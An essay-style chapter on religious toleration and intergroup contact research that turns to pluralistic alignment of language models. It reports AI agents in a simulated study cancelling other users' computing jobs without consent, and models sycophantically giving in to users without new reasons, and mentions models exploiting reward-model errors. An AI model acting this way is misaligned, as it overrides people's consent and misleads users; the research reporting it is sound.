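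Nobody can give up the benefits of national defence in this way, since an army that protects the town protects both councils. When Israel was founded, its government excused about 400 ultra-Orthodox students from military service. This separation worked while the rest of the country could easily serve in their place, but the number of exempt students grew to tens of thousands, and other Israelis increasingly resented the arrangement. In June 2024 Israel's Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the government had no legal basis for continuing the exemption.

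Children are the hardest case, because they have not chosen either council and their parents may belong to different ones. Nozick accepted that children must somehow learn what other communities are like, and that their own community might not want them to. The devout lose control of their school if the secular council decides what devout children have to know about life outside, but some children may never learn enough to leave if the devout council decides.

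## Whether everyday contact makes groups more tolerant

Most Hindus in Pew Research Center's Indian survey respected other religions, and most had few close friends of another religion. If more of them worked or studied beside Muslims, they might become friendlier or find more to quarrel about. The same question arises if the town's two councils consider a shared football league or evening class.

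The American psychologist Gordon Allport gave a hopeful answer in *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954). He drew on studies suggesting that white Americans became less prejudiced after living or working beside black people. His *contact hypothesis* holds that members of different groups become less prejudiced when they meet under the right conditions, which later researchers usually count as four:

- They have equal status in the situation, whatever their status outside it.
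- They share a goal.
- They cooperate to reach it.
- Authorities, law or custom support the contact.

Allport did not expect casual contact to make groups much more tolerant. Paluck, Green and Green (2019), in *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp*, quote his warning that "the more contact the more trouble".

*Can Social Contact Reduce Prejudice and Discrimination?* (Scacco and Warren, 2018) describes three ways contact might reduce prejudice. People may learn that a stereotype is false, become less anxious about meeting the other group, or begin to see things from its point of view. A secular parent who runs a market stall with the scripture teacher might find that the teacher is funny, stop dreading their conversations, and understand why she fears losing her children to the majority's way of life. The parent could still think the teacher's school is bad for children.

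### Liking people and tolerating what they do

Contact could make people more tolerant in Forst's sense by giving them a reason to leave alone a practice they object to. It could also remove the objection itself. A survey that asks only how warmly people feel about a group cannot distinguish these effects, and it fails to detect people who like a neighbour but vote to close her school. People can also defend the rights of a group they dislike. In 1977 David Goldberger, a Jewish lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, defended the right of American Nazis to march in Skokie, Illinois, where many Holocaust survivors lived.

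Political scientists ran into this problem when they tried to measure tolerance over time. For *Communism, Conformity, and Civil Liberties* (1955), the American sociologist Samuel Stouffer asked whether members of a fixed list of groups, including communists, socialists and atheists, should be allowed to give a speech in the respondent's community, teach in a college, or have a book in the public library. In 1954 about 27 per cent of Americans would let an admitted communist speak. By the mid-1970s more than half would, and the country seemed to have become much more tolerant.

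John Sullivan, James Piereson and George Marcus concluded in 1979 that much of the apparent growth in Americans' tolerance was an illusion, because their intolerance had shifted to other groups. Stouffer had asked only about people who were left-wing or irreligious, and fear of communists had since faded, so many people who would now let a communist speak might simply have stopped objecting to communists. The three political scientists instead showed people a list of groups, ranging from communists to the Ku Klux Klan, and asked which they liked least and what that group should be allowed to do. In a national survey in 1978, about half of Americans would let their least-liked group make a speech, and only about a fifth would let its members teach in public schools.

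Suppose that 80 of every 100 secular parents in the town think the scripture school is bad for children, and 40 of those 80 want to close it. Some years later, only 60 think it is bad, and 30 of those want to close it. By Stouffer's method, support for closing the school has fallen from 40 to 30 per cent. The school is safer because fewer parents object to it, but the objectors are no more tolerant than before, since half of them still want to close it.

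The least-liked method has limits too. Nobody used it in 1954, so it cannot show how tolerant Americans were then of the groups they disliked most. It also gives the same score to someone who would silence one group and someone who would silence ten. But unlike most research on contact, it ensures that people are asked about a group they dislike, and so have something to tolerate.

### How much difference contact makes

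Pettigrew and Tropp (2006) combined 515 studies in *A meta-analytic test of intergroup contact theory* and found that contact between groups typically reduces prejudice. However, less prejudiced people are more likely to seek contact, and Paluck, Green and Green point out that 95 per cent of those studies had not assigned it at random. They found 27 randomised experiments that measured results at least a day after the contact began. The average improvement was 0.39 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary). But in the three experiments whose researchers had published a plan of analysis beforehand, it was only 0.016.

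Three experiments are too few to settle the matter, but *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?* (Lowe 2025) combined the results of 41, with 39,623 participants in total. In each, the researchers had registered their main outcomes in advance, which makes it harder to hide disappointing results. Where contact was the only difference between the groups compared, the average improvement was 0.08 standard deviations, enough to raise the share of people giving a friendly answer from 50 to 54 per cent. Programmes that combined contact with something else, such as job training, averaged 0.13. Lowe's model predicts that about a quarter of future programmes will make relations worse.

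In *Reducing Prejudice*, Clochard (2026) is more optimistic. Across 61 papers on face-to-face contact, he found an average improvement of 0.29, or 0.15 in the registered studies. He also found signs that researchers had selectively reported favourable results, though correcting for unpublished studies lowered his average only to 0.24. He and Lowe disagree partly because Lowe counted only the outcomes that researchers had named as primary. When Lowe applied this rule to 13 studies that an earlier version of Clochard's analysis also covered, their average fell from 0.12 to 0.04. On either estimate, contact helps a little on average, but Lowe's is the safer guide for a town planning a new programme because researchers had less freedom to choose the results behind it.

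### Football, computer classes and cricket

In 2014 the Islamic State drove about 100,000 Christians from their homes in northern Iraq, and many of them believe their Muslim neighbours were complicit. For *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*, Mousa (2020) recruited 42 amateur Christian teams for two-month football leagues. Mousa gave each team three extra players, choosing at random whether they would be Muslims or fellow Christians. Nearly all of Allport's conditions held, and the Islamic State had displaced the Muslim players too.

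Christians with Muslim teammates were 26 percentage points more likely than other Christians to vote for a Muslim from another team for a sportsmanship award. They were 13 points more willing to join a mixed team the next season. Six months later, they were 49 points more likely to be training with Muslims. Some had kept their old teammates, but 15 per cent of the mixed teams had recruited Muslims from other teams or from the neighbourhood.

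This goodwill barely extended to strangers. Mousa gave every player an $8 voucher for a restaurant in Muslim-majority Mosul, a 40-minute drive away, and invited them all to a mixed dinner. Players from mixed teams were not detectably more likely to visit the restaurant or attend the dinner. They were no more comfortable with the idea of Muslim neighbours and blamed Muslim civilians for Christian suffering as much as before, although they agreed more strongly that Iraq's ethnic and religious divisions are arbitrary. The comparison is a little unfair, because driving to Mosul takes money and courage that voting for a fellow player does not. With samples of 183 to 459 players, the study could also have missed small effects.

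Scacco and Warren worked with 849 young Christian and Muslim men in Kaduna, a Nigerian city with a history of deadly religious riots. They randomly assigned some to 16 weeks of computer training, in either mixed or single-religion classes, and the rest to no training. Mixed classes did not change how much the men agreed with stereotypes about the other religion. To measure discrimination, the researchers had the men play games for real money, including one in which each man decided how much to share with a partner. Men from mixed classes favoured their own religion less than men from single-religion classes did.

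The men from mixed classes discriminated only slightly less than men who had taken no class. Most of the gap between the mixed and single-religion classes arose because the single-religion classes had increased discrimination. Lowe notes that men from these classes gave more money to both religions than men who had taken no class, but the increase was larger for their own religion, so the added discrimination was not simple hostility. People in the town might worry that its separate schools have a similar effect, but in the five experiments that allowed Lowe to compare single-group contact with no programme, he found no general sign of harm.

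*Types of Contact* (Lowe, 2021) used cricket to separate the effects of cooperation and competition. According to the Indian news site ThePrint, Lowe recruited 1,261 men of different castes in Uttar Pradesh for a study built around eight month-long leagues. He randomly chose who would play, whether their teams would be mixed, and which teams they would face. Playing alongside men of other castes led to more friendships across caste lines, more efficient trade and less favouritism. Playing against them generally reduced contact between castes, but the estimates for opponents were imprecise, so there is stronger evidence that playing together helps than that playing against each other harms. Lowe paid some players for their own performance and others for their team's, and sharing a team with other castes helped about equally in both cases, so competition within a team did no damage.

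### Why goodwill stays with the people met

The football result is typical. In experiments that measured both, Lowe found that contact improved attitudes and behaviour towards the whole group less than it improved outcomes that included the people participants had met, by 0.14 to 0.20 standard deviations. This may be because people treat a likeable member of the other group as an exception. For example, the secular parent may decide that the scripture teacher is "not like the rest of them".

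Meeting more people from another group might make it harder to form close ties with any of them. Lowe and his colleagues tested this in India by having Hindus work with either the same Muslim for six days or a different one each day. Those who kept one partner formed stronger social and economic ties. Only those who met several Muslims changed their beliefs about Muslims in general, and even they did not behave differently towards Muslims they had not met.

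In Lowe's analysis, face-to-face experiments that met all four of Allport's conditions did no better than the rest. In one of these, Norwegian recruits shared rooms with members of ethnic minorities for eight weeks of army training. They came to think better of immigrants' work ethic but were no more likely to think that immigrants made Norway a better place to live.

The conditions may still help. In a Mexican experiment, supporters of rival parties did a ten-minute task together, and the benefits lasted only when both partners' answers counted equally. Clochard found that studies with a stronger common goal tended to have smaller effects, but those studies also differed in many other ways. The cricket leagues are better evidence because Lowe assigned common goals at random.

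A programme may need to involve whole communities to change how strangers treat each other. Grady, Wolfe and colleagues (2023), in *How contact can promote societal change amid conflict*, studied Nigerian farmers and herders. Ten communities took part in an 18-month programme, and five served as a comparison. Mixed committees spent $27,000 on shared projects such as boreholes, residents discussed the conflict in public forums, and community leaders received help with mediation. Afterwards, people in the ten communities reported better attitudes and more security, and herders were more likely to visit the farmers' markets. Most residents had not taken part directly, so the change had apparently spread. But the study covered only fifteen communities, and the committees and mediation may have helped more by settling disputes than by making people friendlier.

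### Ordinary neighbours and colleagues

Researchers organised all this contact, but most people meet other groups at work, at school or on the street. To study this everyday contact, researchers survey the same people several times. *A comparative multi-method re-analysis of the longitudinal evidence for causal intergroup contact* (Friehs, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) covers 31 sets of survey data from 33,348 people.

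Friehs and colleagues used the same statistical model as most earlier researchers and found that people who reported more contact in one survey had slightly warmer attitudes in the next. But lasting differences between people could produce this pattern. For example, someone with an authoritarian outlook may both avoid other groups and dislike them year after year. The researchers therefore also compared each person with that person's own average. Having more contact than usual did not predict warmer attitudes later (average correlation 0.008, 95 per cent confidence interval about −0.006 to 0.021). People who consistently had more contact than others also had consistently warmer attitudes, with a correlation of about 0.3, but this does not show which caused which.

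Only about a quarter of the datasets were large enough on their own to detect effects of the usual size, though the combined estimate is fairly precise. A bigger limitation is that no survey followed people for more than four years. If growing up on a mixed street makes someone friendlier for life, this method would count that friendliness as a lasting difference between people, not as an effect of contact. The reanalysis is good evidence that a few more conversations this year will not change many minds by next year. It is weaker evidence about contact in childhood, the period the town's two groups are most anxious to keep control of.

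Living near people is a still weaker form of contact, since neighbours may never speak. In 2007 the American political scientist Robert Putnam reported on a survey of about 30,000 Americans. Those in ethnically diverse areas trusted their neighbours less, including neighbours of their own race, and seemed to "hunker down". In 2020 Peter Dinesen, Merlin Schaeffer and Kim Sønderskov combined 87 studies and found that diversity and trust were negatively related on average, but very weakly, with a correlation of about −0.03. The relationship was strongest for trust in neighbours. Such a weak relationship gives little reason to think diversity threatens peace, though diversity does not seem to build trust by itself either. Trust is also different from toleration, since people can distrust their neighbours and still defend their right to worship.

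### Groups that disagree about how to live

Few of these studies concern rival conceptions of the good. Putnam and the Dinesen team studied ethnic diversity, and the cricket league research concerned caste, which is largely a matter of rank. Of the 41 experiments that Lowe combined, 15 per cent concerned religion and another 15 per cent political parties. Most of the others concerned ethnicity, caste, immigration or gender.

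The Iraqi and Nigerian experiments brought together people of different religions, but the hostility between them also had a lot to do with recent violence. A Christian striker can pass to a Muslim winger without either of them considering whether the other's religion is true. The main outcomes also didn't measure whether participants would tolerate a practice they condemned. Mousa calls it tolerant to train with Muslims or vote for one. These are valuable signs of friendliness, but a Christian who does them may have no objection to overcome.

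Some experiments resemble the town's dispute more closely. Paluck, Green and Green describe one in which heterosexual teachers in an evangelical Christian community met lesbian, gay and bisexual volunteers for nine hours of discussion over two months. In another, which Lowe reviews, Americans discussed the 2020 election online with a supporter of the other party. Three days later, their animosity towards that party was 0.36 standard deviations lower than that of people who had written about the election on their own. This is a large effect for a single conversation, and it suggests people need not avoid the subject that divides them. But both experiments were about prejudice or animosity, and a person can lose either without becoming more willing to protect what they think is wrong.

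What people talk about may matter more than whom they meet. In Florida, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla sent canvassers door to door to talk with residents and ask them to consider transgender people's point of view. According to Lowe, these conversations improved attitudes by 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, and by about half as much in later experiments. Whether the canvasser was transgender mattered much less. The conversations seem to have worked by weakening people's disapproval. The devout are unlikely to welcome a programme that works this way, because their disapproval of secular schooling is part of their faith.

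The councils could test whether contact makes the town more tolerant by picking parents at random from both groups to run a playground together for a year. They would then ask all the parents, including those not picked, whether they thought the other group's school was wrong and whether they would vote to keep its funding. If the parents who ran the playground objected to the school as much as the others did but were more willing to vote for its funding, contact would have made them more tolerant. They might instead come to like each other more without changing how they would vote.

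## What happens when one AI system is trained on conflicting values

The town's two groups might use the same AI chatbot even if they never shared a playground. A chatbot runs on a *language model*, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Developers tune these models with the judgments of many people, who disagree much as the town's parents do. Researchers in *pluralistic alignment* want AI systems to serve people with differing values instead of following one average set of values.

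### From raters' choices to a model's answers

The usual way to tune a model is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Developers start with a model that can already answer questions, and then take three steps:

1. The model writes two answers to the same question, and people called raters choose the one they prefer.
2. The developers use many such choices to fit a *reward model*, a second program that gives any answer a score. The more raters prefer one answer to another, the bigger the gap between their scores should be.
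3. They adjust the original model so that its answers score higher. A penalty keeps it from departing too far from its earlier behaviour, because a model that chases the score alone can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

For the second step, developers usually rely on the *Bradley–Terry model*, a formula that turns scores into a probability. If r(P) and r(Q) are the scores of two answers, then

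probability that a rater prefers P = e^r(P) / (e^r(P) + e^r(Q))

Let P be the answer that every child should learn how other people live, and Q the answer that a community should teach its children its own law. If 60 per cent of raters prefer P and 40 per cent prefer Q, the scores r(P) and r(Q) fit the data when r(P) is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The formula treats the raters as interchangeable, so it treats the 40 per cent's preference for Q as random variation around a shared judgment.

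The third step turns this gap into behaviour. If β is the weight of the penalty, the ideal tuned model follows the rule

new odds of P against Q = original odds × e^(gap/β)

If the starting odds are equal and the weight is 0.1, the new odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1. The table shows this case and others.

| Raters who prefer P | Original model chooses P over Q | Penalty weight | Tuned model chooses P over Q |
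|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 0.1 | 98% |
| 60% | 50% | 1 | 60% |
| 60% | 10% | 1 | 14% |
| 51% | 50% | 0.1 | 60% |
| 51% | 50% | No penalty | 100% |

The model can therefore give an answer almost every time even when only a modest majority of raters preferred it. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that this would happen even if the reward model were perfect. The tuned model matches the raters only if the weight is 1 and the original model was equally likely to give either answer, which it rarely is. When the researchers had the model Llama-2-7B write pairs of answers, it was often far more likely to produce one than the other. They suggest length may be part of the reason, since longer answers are usually less probable.

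They propose a different penalty, which rewards the model for varying its answers. On a measure where zero means the tuned model matches the reward model perfectly, this penalty reduced Llama-2-7B's score from 2.23 to 1.57. A match is not always desirable, because if 40 per cent of raters got a sum wrong, the model should not get it wrong 40 per cent of the time. But on the school question, a model that gives P 98 per cent of the time misleads anyone who takes its answers as a guide to what people think.

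When there are more than two answers, the scores tend to favour compromises. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that with unlimited data and a separate score for every answer, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by a voting rule called the *Borda count*. An answer's Borda score is the average share of raters who prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative.

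Suppose the raters compare three school laws. The first funds only common schools, the second funds any school that teaches a shared core, and the third funds any school at all. Sixty per cent rank them in that order. The other 40 per cent rank the shared core first, any school second and common schools last. Common schools beat each alternative by 60 to 40, so their average score is 60. The shared core gets 40 per cent against common schools and 100 per cent against any school, so it wins with an average of 70.

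A town might welcome this result, but the result depends on which answers the raters see. If the model words the shared-core answer in four ways, and raters choose between the wordings at random, each wording averages only 58. Common schools then rank first, although no rater has changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues also note that many developers replace the raters' split with the majority's choice before fitting the scores, which makes a 60/40 split look the same as unanimity.

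### What a single score leaves out

Raters may split 60/40 because they all have firm views, or because most of them find the two answers on a par and choose only because they have to. The reward gap is 0.41 in both cases. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that researchers generally collect this data without letting raters say that two options are incomparable.

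Adding that option to the form would not be enough, because a reward model gives each answer a single number and so cannot represent parity.

Developers could instead keep a separate score for each aim and list the options that no other option beats on every aim. Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that this does not identify hard choices either. Preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake would both be on the list, since each does better on some aim, but nobody finds that choice hard. Replacing scores with written principles doesn't help either. *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out that the principles don't settle which of them comes first in a given case.

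This matters less for a chatbot than for an AI system that makes decisions. A reward model scores text, and a text saying that neither school is better can get the highest score, so a chatbot can learn to describe parity. But a system that allocated the town's school budget by maximising a score would, in every choice, treat either one option as best or the top options as exactly tied.

### Three targets for a pluralistic model

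If matching the majority is the wrong aim, developers need another. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish three:

- An *Overton* pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. Asked how the town should school its children, the model would set out the case for common schools, the case for scripture schools, and the positions in between.
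- A *steerable* model faithfully adopts a perspective that someone specifies. If a devout mother asked what her tradition would say about science lessons, it would reason from the law, and it would reason from the value of choice if a secular neighbour asked it to.
- A *distributional* model gives each answer as often as a particular population does. If 60 per cent of the town favoured common schools, so would 60 per cent of the model's answers. Someone who asked once would probably get only one side.

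The distributional target is more useful to a researcher simulating a survey than to a parent seeking advice. It also requires choosing which population to match, and it reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity. An Overton model needs a standard for which answers are reasonable. If the standard is too loose, the model creates a false balance between strong and weak positions. A steerable model needs limits on which perspectives it will adopt, and it may produce a caricature when asked for "the devout view", since devout people disagree among themselves. Deciding who should make these choices is as much a political question as a technical one.

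A model can also match a population's overall opinions while misrepresenting every group within it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two groups of equal size. In one, 80 per cent choose option A, and in the other, 20 per cent do. A model that reverses the two groups still exactly matches the population average of 50 per cent. In the town, such a model would get the overall vote right but attribute each group's opinions to the other.

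A model can move towards one of the three targets while moving away from another. Researchers had found that tuned models give less varied answers than the originals. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* attributes most of this loss to two changes: tuning removes irrelevant and unhelpful material, and it produces longer answers that combine what the original model would have spread over several. Tuning can therefore move a model away from the distributional target and towards the Overton one, but how close it gets has to be measured.

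### Answers that raters never see

Raters can choose only among the answers they are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If the model almost never writes the religious reply, raters will rarely have the chance to choose it.

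The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose among four replies to each. For most requests, the replies ranged either from traditional and religious values to secular ones or from economic and physical security to self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their replies leaned towards secular values and self-expression. These replies matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences.

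That figure may exaggerate the problem, because the main analysis excluded every case in which someone preferred a Llama model's ordinary reply to the three the researchers had prepared. The finding about variety does not depend on those choices. When a model wrote four replies to a request, the set included a traditional one only 15 per cent of the time on average. Asking for four replies "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60 per cent. The models could evidently write traditional replies, but seldom did so by default. For the devout, this problem arises before anyone has to decide how to count votes, and it is easy to reduce.

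### Keeping or overriding disagreement

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested what happens when developers override disagreement among raters. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a model's answers to prompts about gender. The 1,761 answers had an average of about three raters each, who gave different ratings in 85 per cent of cases. The researchers then tuned seven models on the toxicity ratings, handling disagreement in five ways, and had another AI model score the results.

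| Ratings used for tuning | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average for each answer | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| The first rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only ratings on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53 per cent more than majority vote did. The poor result in the last row may be partly due to having less data, since requiring unanimity leaves only about one answer in seven to learn from. The amount of data is less likely to explain the gap between averaging and majority vote, because both reduce each answer's ratings to one. An average still reflects one rater's view that an answer is highly toxic, which a majority vote discards.

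Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is information and not just noise. Their results support this, but averaging did about as well as keeping everything, so a model can get most of the benefit without learning from the disagreement itself. They measured whether models became less toxic but did not measure whether both sides of a dispute could find their views in the answers.

The choice of raters made a smaller difference. Models tuned on women's ratings were slightly less toxic, by 0.035, than those tuned on men's. For the same answers, men had given lower toxicity ratings than women.

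### How much of the range models cover

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu et al., 2025) tested whether people see their views in a model's answers. In the study, 1,208 Americans each wrote opinions on three contested questions and voted on other people's opinions. The researchers used the votes to sort people into groups with distinct views. For gun control, there were six groups. Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how well each of eight models' answers represented their own perspective. The researchers counted a view as covered by a model if the group that held it gave an average rating of at least 4.

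On average, the eight models each covered between 35 and 41 per cent of the views on a question. Together they covered 69 per cent, so nearly a third of the views were missing from all of them. When the researchers weighted views by how many people held them, seven of the eight models scored lower than a hypothetical model that satisfied only the largest group on every question.

The test is strict, since a group may give a low rating to an answer that states its view accurately but briefly, or next to a view it dislikes. Still, the results suggest that tuning does not reliably satisfy even the majority. The study also compared the models with an earlier ranking of political slant. The models that covered more views tended to seem more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and neutrality. Seven models are too few to establish a trend, but a bland answer could seem neutral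 by leaving most views out.

Better instructions can widen the range of what models say. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared book reviews by people and by models. When the researchers told the models to write as different characters, Gemini 2.5 raised 98 per cent of the topics that human reviewers raised, and GPT-4.1 raised 63 per cent. All the models did considerably worse at reproducing people's opinions on those topics. A chatbot might similarly mention religion whenever it discusses the town's schools but never give the devout argument for them.

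Research also finds limits on how far models can be steered. *POW* (2025) reports that most of the audited models could not or would not argue for authoritarian positions, or for positions that were both economically right-wing and socially liberal. *Beyond Factual Accuracy* (2026) tested whether models keep to a perspective the user requests. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better when the researchers supplied documents supporting that perspective, so part of the difficulty seems to be finding the right material. A devout school that wanted an assistant to keep to its perspective might get better results by giving it the community's own texts than by telling it to "be devout".

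### A model that agrees with everyone

All three targets concern what a model's answers contain. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) argues that varied output is not enough, because tuning also teaches models *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with whoever is using them. Raters often prefer answers that agree with them, and the reward model learns this preference along with the others.

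A chatbot could meet the distributional target by agreeing with every user. If 60 per cent of the town's users tell it they favour common schools and 40 per cent say they favour scripture schools, its answers will match the town's opinions exactly. But no user will have heard the other side's case from it, and each may be surprised at the next council meeting that anyone objects.

Vishwarupe and colleagues tested how models respond to pressure. In each of 198 conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a user made a contestable claim while asking for advice, then insisted on a stronger version without offering new evidence. The model moved towards the user 73 per cent of the time. Independent coders judged that only 18 per cent of its revisions rested on a new reason, and that in 49 per cent the model simply gave in. GPT-4o moved towards the user in 81 of 100 conversations, and 11 per cent of its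 revisions rested on a new reason. The models held firm most often on factual questions and least often on personal and professional ones, where values matter more.

The researchers call the study illustrative, and its figures should be interpreted cautiously. They wrote the prompts themselves, and a third of the users' original claims were broadly correct, so some shifts towards the user's view may have been reasonable. They also told the coders to record a revision as giving in whenever its basis was unclear. They treat their figures for giving in as minimums, but this rule would, if anything, make them too high.

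A larger study, *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026), found a similar pattern. It checked models' answers against the opinions in about 1,200 Reddit threads. The answers covered fewer of those opinions when the question revealed what the user believed. Reddit's users are not typical of the public, but that matters less here because the study compared answers to the same questions with and without the user's belief.

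The objection therefore succeeds against the distributional target, which a flatterer can meet perfectly. It has less force against the other two. A devout father who asks for his tradition's view of science lessons knows that he is getting one view, and the model need not argue with him. It is a problem if he mentions his faith in passing, asks what would be best for his daughter, and gets the same answer. An Overton answer shows him the conflicting views, provided the model does not drop the other side after he states his own. Researchers who want to know whether a model is pluralistic should test it after users have stated their beliefs, and again after they push back.

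Developers could also overcorrect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) says a model is sycophantic if it leaves out other perspectives to avoid discomfort, but also if it shows "false balance toward absent parties". This means hedging about something true to avoid seeming dismissive of people outside the conversation. If the town's test scores clearly showed that one school's pupils read better, a model that called the matter disputed would be flattering the other school.

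Newer models differ in how they handle requests that involve a conflict of values. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) tested six models on 100 such requests. Claude Opus 4.7 asked a clarifying question instead of answering 60 per cent of the time and Llama 3.3 did so 42 per cent of the time, while GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-R1 nearly always answered directly. Asking may help a model find out whether a parent wants one tradition's view or the whole range, but it may also tell the model what to agree with. Researchers can distinguish the two only by looking at what the model says after the parent replies.

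## Whose values an AI system should serve

Suppose the council buys the same AI tutor for every school in the town. A twelve-year-old from a devout family types, "Would it be wrong for me to stop keeping the law when I grow up?" A classmate who has heard one figure at school and another at home asks how old the Earth is. Somebody has to decide in advance how the tutor will handle such questions, and researchers disagree about who should decide and what they should aim for.

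### A separate tutor for each community

The council could give each community its own version. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue for building AI this way in *Societal and technological progress*. They think much AI alignment research relies on an unstated "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that people with enough time, information and reasoning ability would agree on one ethics. They want to see what AI safety looks like without this axiom, much as geometers replaced Euclid's axiom about parallel lines and got a different geometry that is just as consistent. They take their central image from Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing together "a very large, elaborate, polychrome quilt".

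They think courts, legislatures and habits of compromise hold a diverse society together, and that such a society doesn't need shared values. They would let communities shape the AI systems they use, give those systems more information about their setting, and keep updating them from feedback. Users, app developers, platforms and regulators would share authority, and the company that built the underlying model would maintain basic safety limits.

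Their best argument is practical. A system built for every setting must be acceptable in the strictest one, which makes it bland. A tutor designed to offend neither community would probably tell the girl that this is a personal matter and that she should talk to an adult she trusts. A tutor built for the scripture school could explain what the tradition's scholars have written about doubt.

But the girl had no part in choosing her tutor. The school's governors would probably choose it, and if she wanted to know about life outside, she might have only a tutor designed to keep her in the community. Regulators could require every tutor to tell children their legal rights, but then both communities' tutors would have to meet a shared standard. The tutor would also have to know which community a child belongs to. Leibo and colleagues admit that such information is often personal, and suggest safeguards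 such as processing it on the user's own device.

They also doubt that communities will converge on facts, because communities differ in what they accept as evidence. This goes too far for the age of the Earth, which is the same whatever each school accepts as evidence. Their proposal doesn't depend on the claim about facts, since the communities could have separate tutors for religion and share one for geology.

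### When separate agents share a budget

Separate systems may also have to deal with each other, for instance if the two tutors need to book the same laboratory or human teacher. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied AI *agents*, systems that act for a user instead of only answering questions. They built 77 scenarios in four simulated settings: researchers with a joint computing budget, programmers trying to get code into a release before a deadline, urgent patients at a fully booked clinic, and groups placing a food order or booking a trip. In each, they compared one agent that served everyone with a team that had a separate agent for each user.

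The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 when the agents in a team could message each other.

| Setting | What the researchers measured | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of completed work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Code release | Value of code included, as a share of the best feasible plan | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic, with details spread over several calls | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% |

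In the group orders and bookings, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. Across the models tested, a single agent honoured it about twice as often as a team of agents did.

The teams failed in different ways. As teams sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the proportion of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. In the group orders, agents often checked out before another user's request reached them. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' computing jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

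These users wanted scarce resources, but the scenarios did not require them to disagree about how to live. The researchers had also assigned a value to every job, so they could score each group's result. The town has no agreed score, and even an agreed one can leave out something people care about. Runs in which agents interfered with other users' jobs usually scored higher, although few people would want an agent that cancels their neighbour's work.

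The study is still a reason not to assume that separate systems will resolve their conflicts, but it also shows that a single agent is not the only remedy. For the code release, the researchers told every agent the release manager's order of priority and added a team lead to announce which request to drop. The teams then reached 97 per cent, more than the single agent had. Opus 5 agents did about as well without a lead once they knew the order. Two tutors could likewise share a laboratory by following a common rule, but nobody in the town holds a position like the release manager's from which to set one.

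### Principles both communities could accept

In 2020 Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, proposed looking for such rules the way Rawls had looked for principles of justice. He argued that even if someone found the true moral theory, they could not convince everyone else of it, so building it into a powerful technology would impose it on people who reject it. He suggested that fair principles could instead come from human rights, where an overlapping consensus might already exist, or from Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing their own beliefs or position in society.

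Someone choosing the tutor's rules from behind the veil of ignorance would not know whether they were devout or secular, a parent or a child. They would probably want a tutor that neither recruits children nor lies to them. Since they might turn out to be the girl, they would also want it to tell her that she can legally leave her religion once she is an adult.

Gabriel and Keeling develop the proposal in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025). They argue that neither aligning AI with human intentions nor making it "helpful, honest and harmless" gives a system adequate guidance when it deals with many parties in different fields. In a talk with the same title, Gabriel added that both aims neglect the need to justify an AI system's actions to the people they affect. He thinks AI should instead be aligned with whatever principles come out of a fair process. These principles can vary with the setting,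 and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also allows for local customs.

Only this proposal starts from what the town owes both groups. But like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, such principles may win agreement by leaving the hard cases open. Gabriel himself observed that rights against being harmed have wide support but settle few questions, while rights to goods such as education give more guidance but have less support. Both communities could agree that the tutor must respect parents and children but still disagree about whether it should praise a child for questioning the law.

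A fair process might settle that question, but the groups may also disagree about which process is fair. The majority would want one vote per adult, and the devout would want each community to have an equal say. Whoever chose between these procedures would decide much of the outcome before anyone discussed the tutor.

### A floor under every tutor

In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) object to aligning AI with people's existing values. They cite a UNICEF estimate that adults subject roughly 80 per cent of children aged 2 to 14 to violent discipline in a given month. They also cite surveys in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt, where about nine in ten people said it was common to get a job through connections. An AI system that faithfully served such values would help parents discipline their children violently and help managers hire people because of their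 connections.

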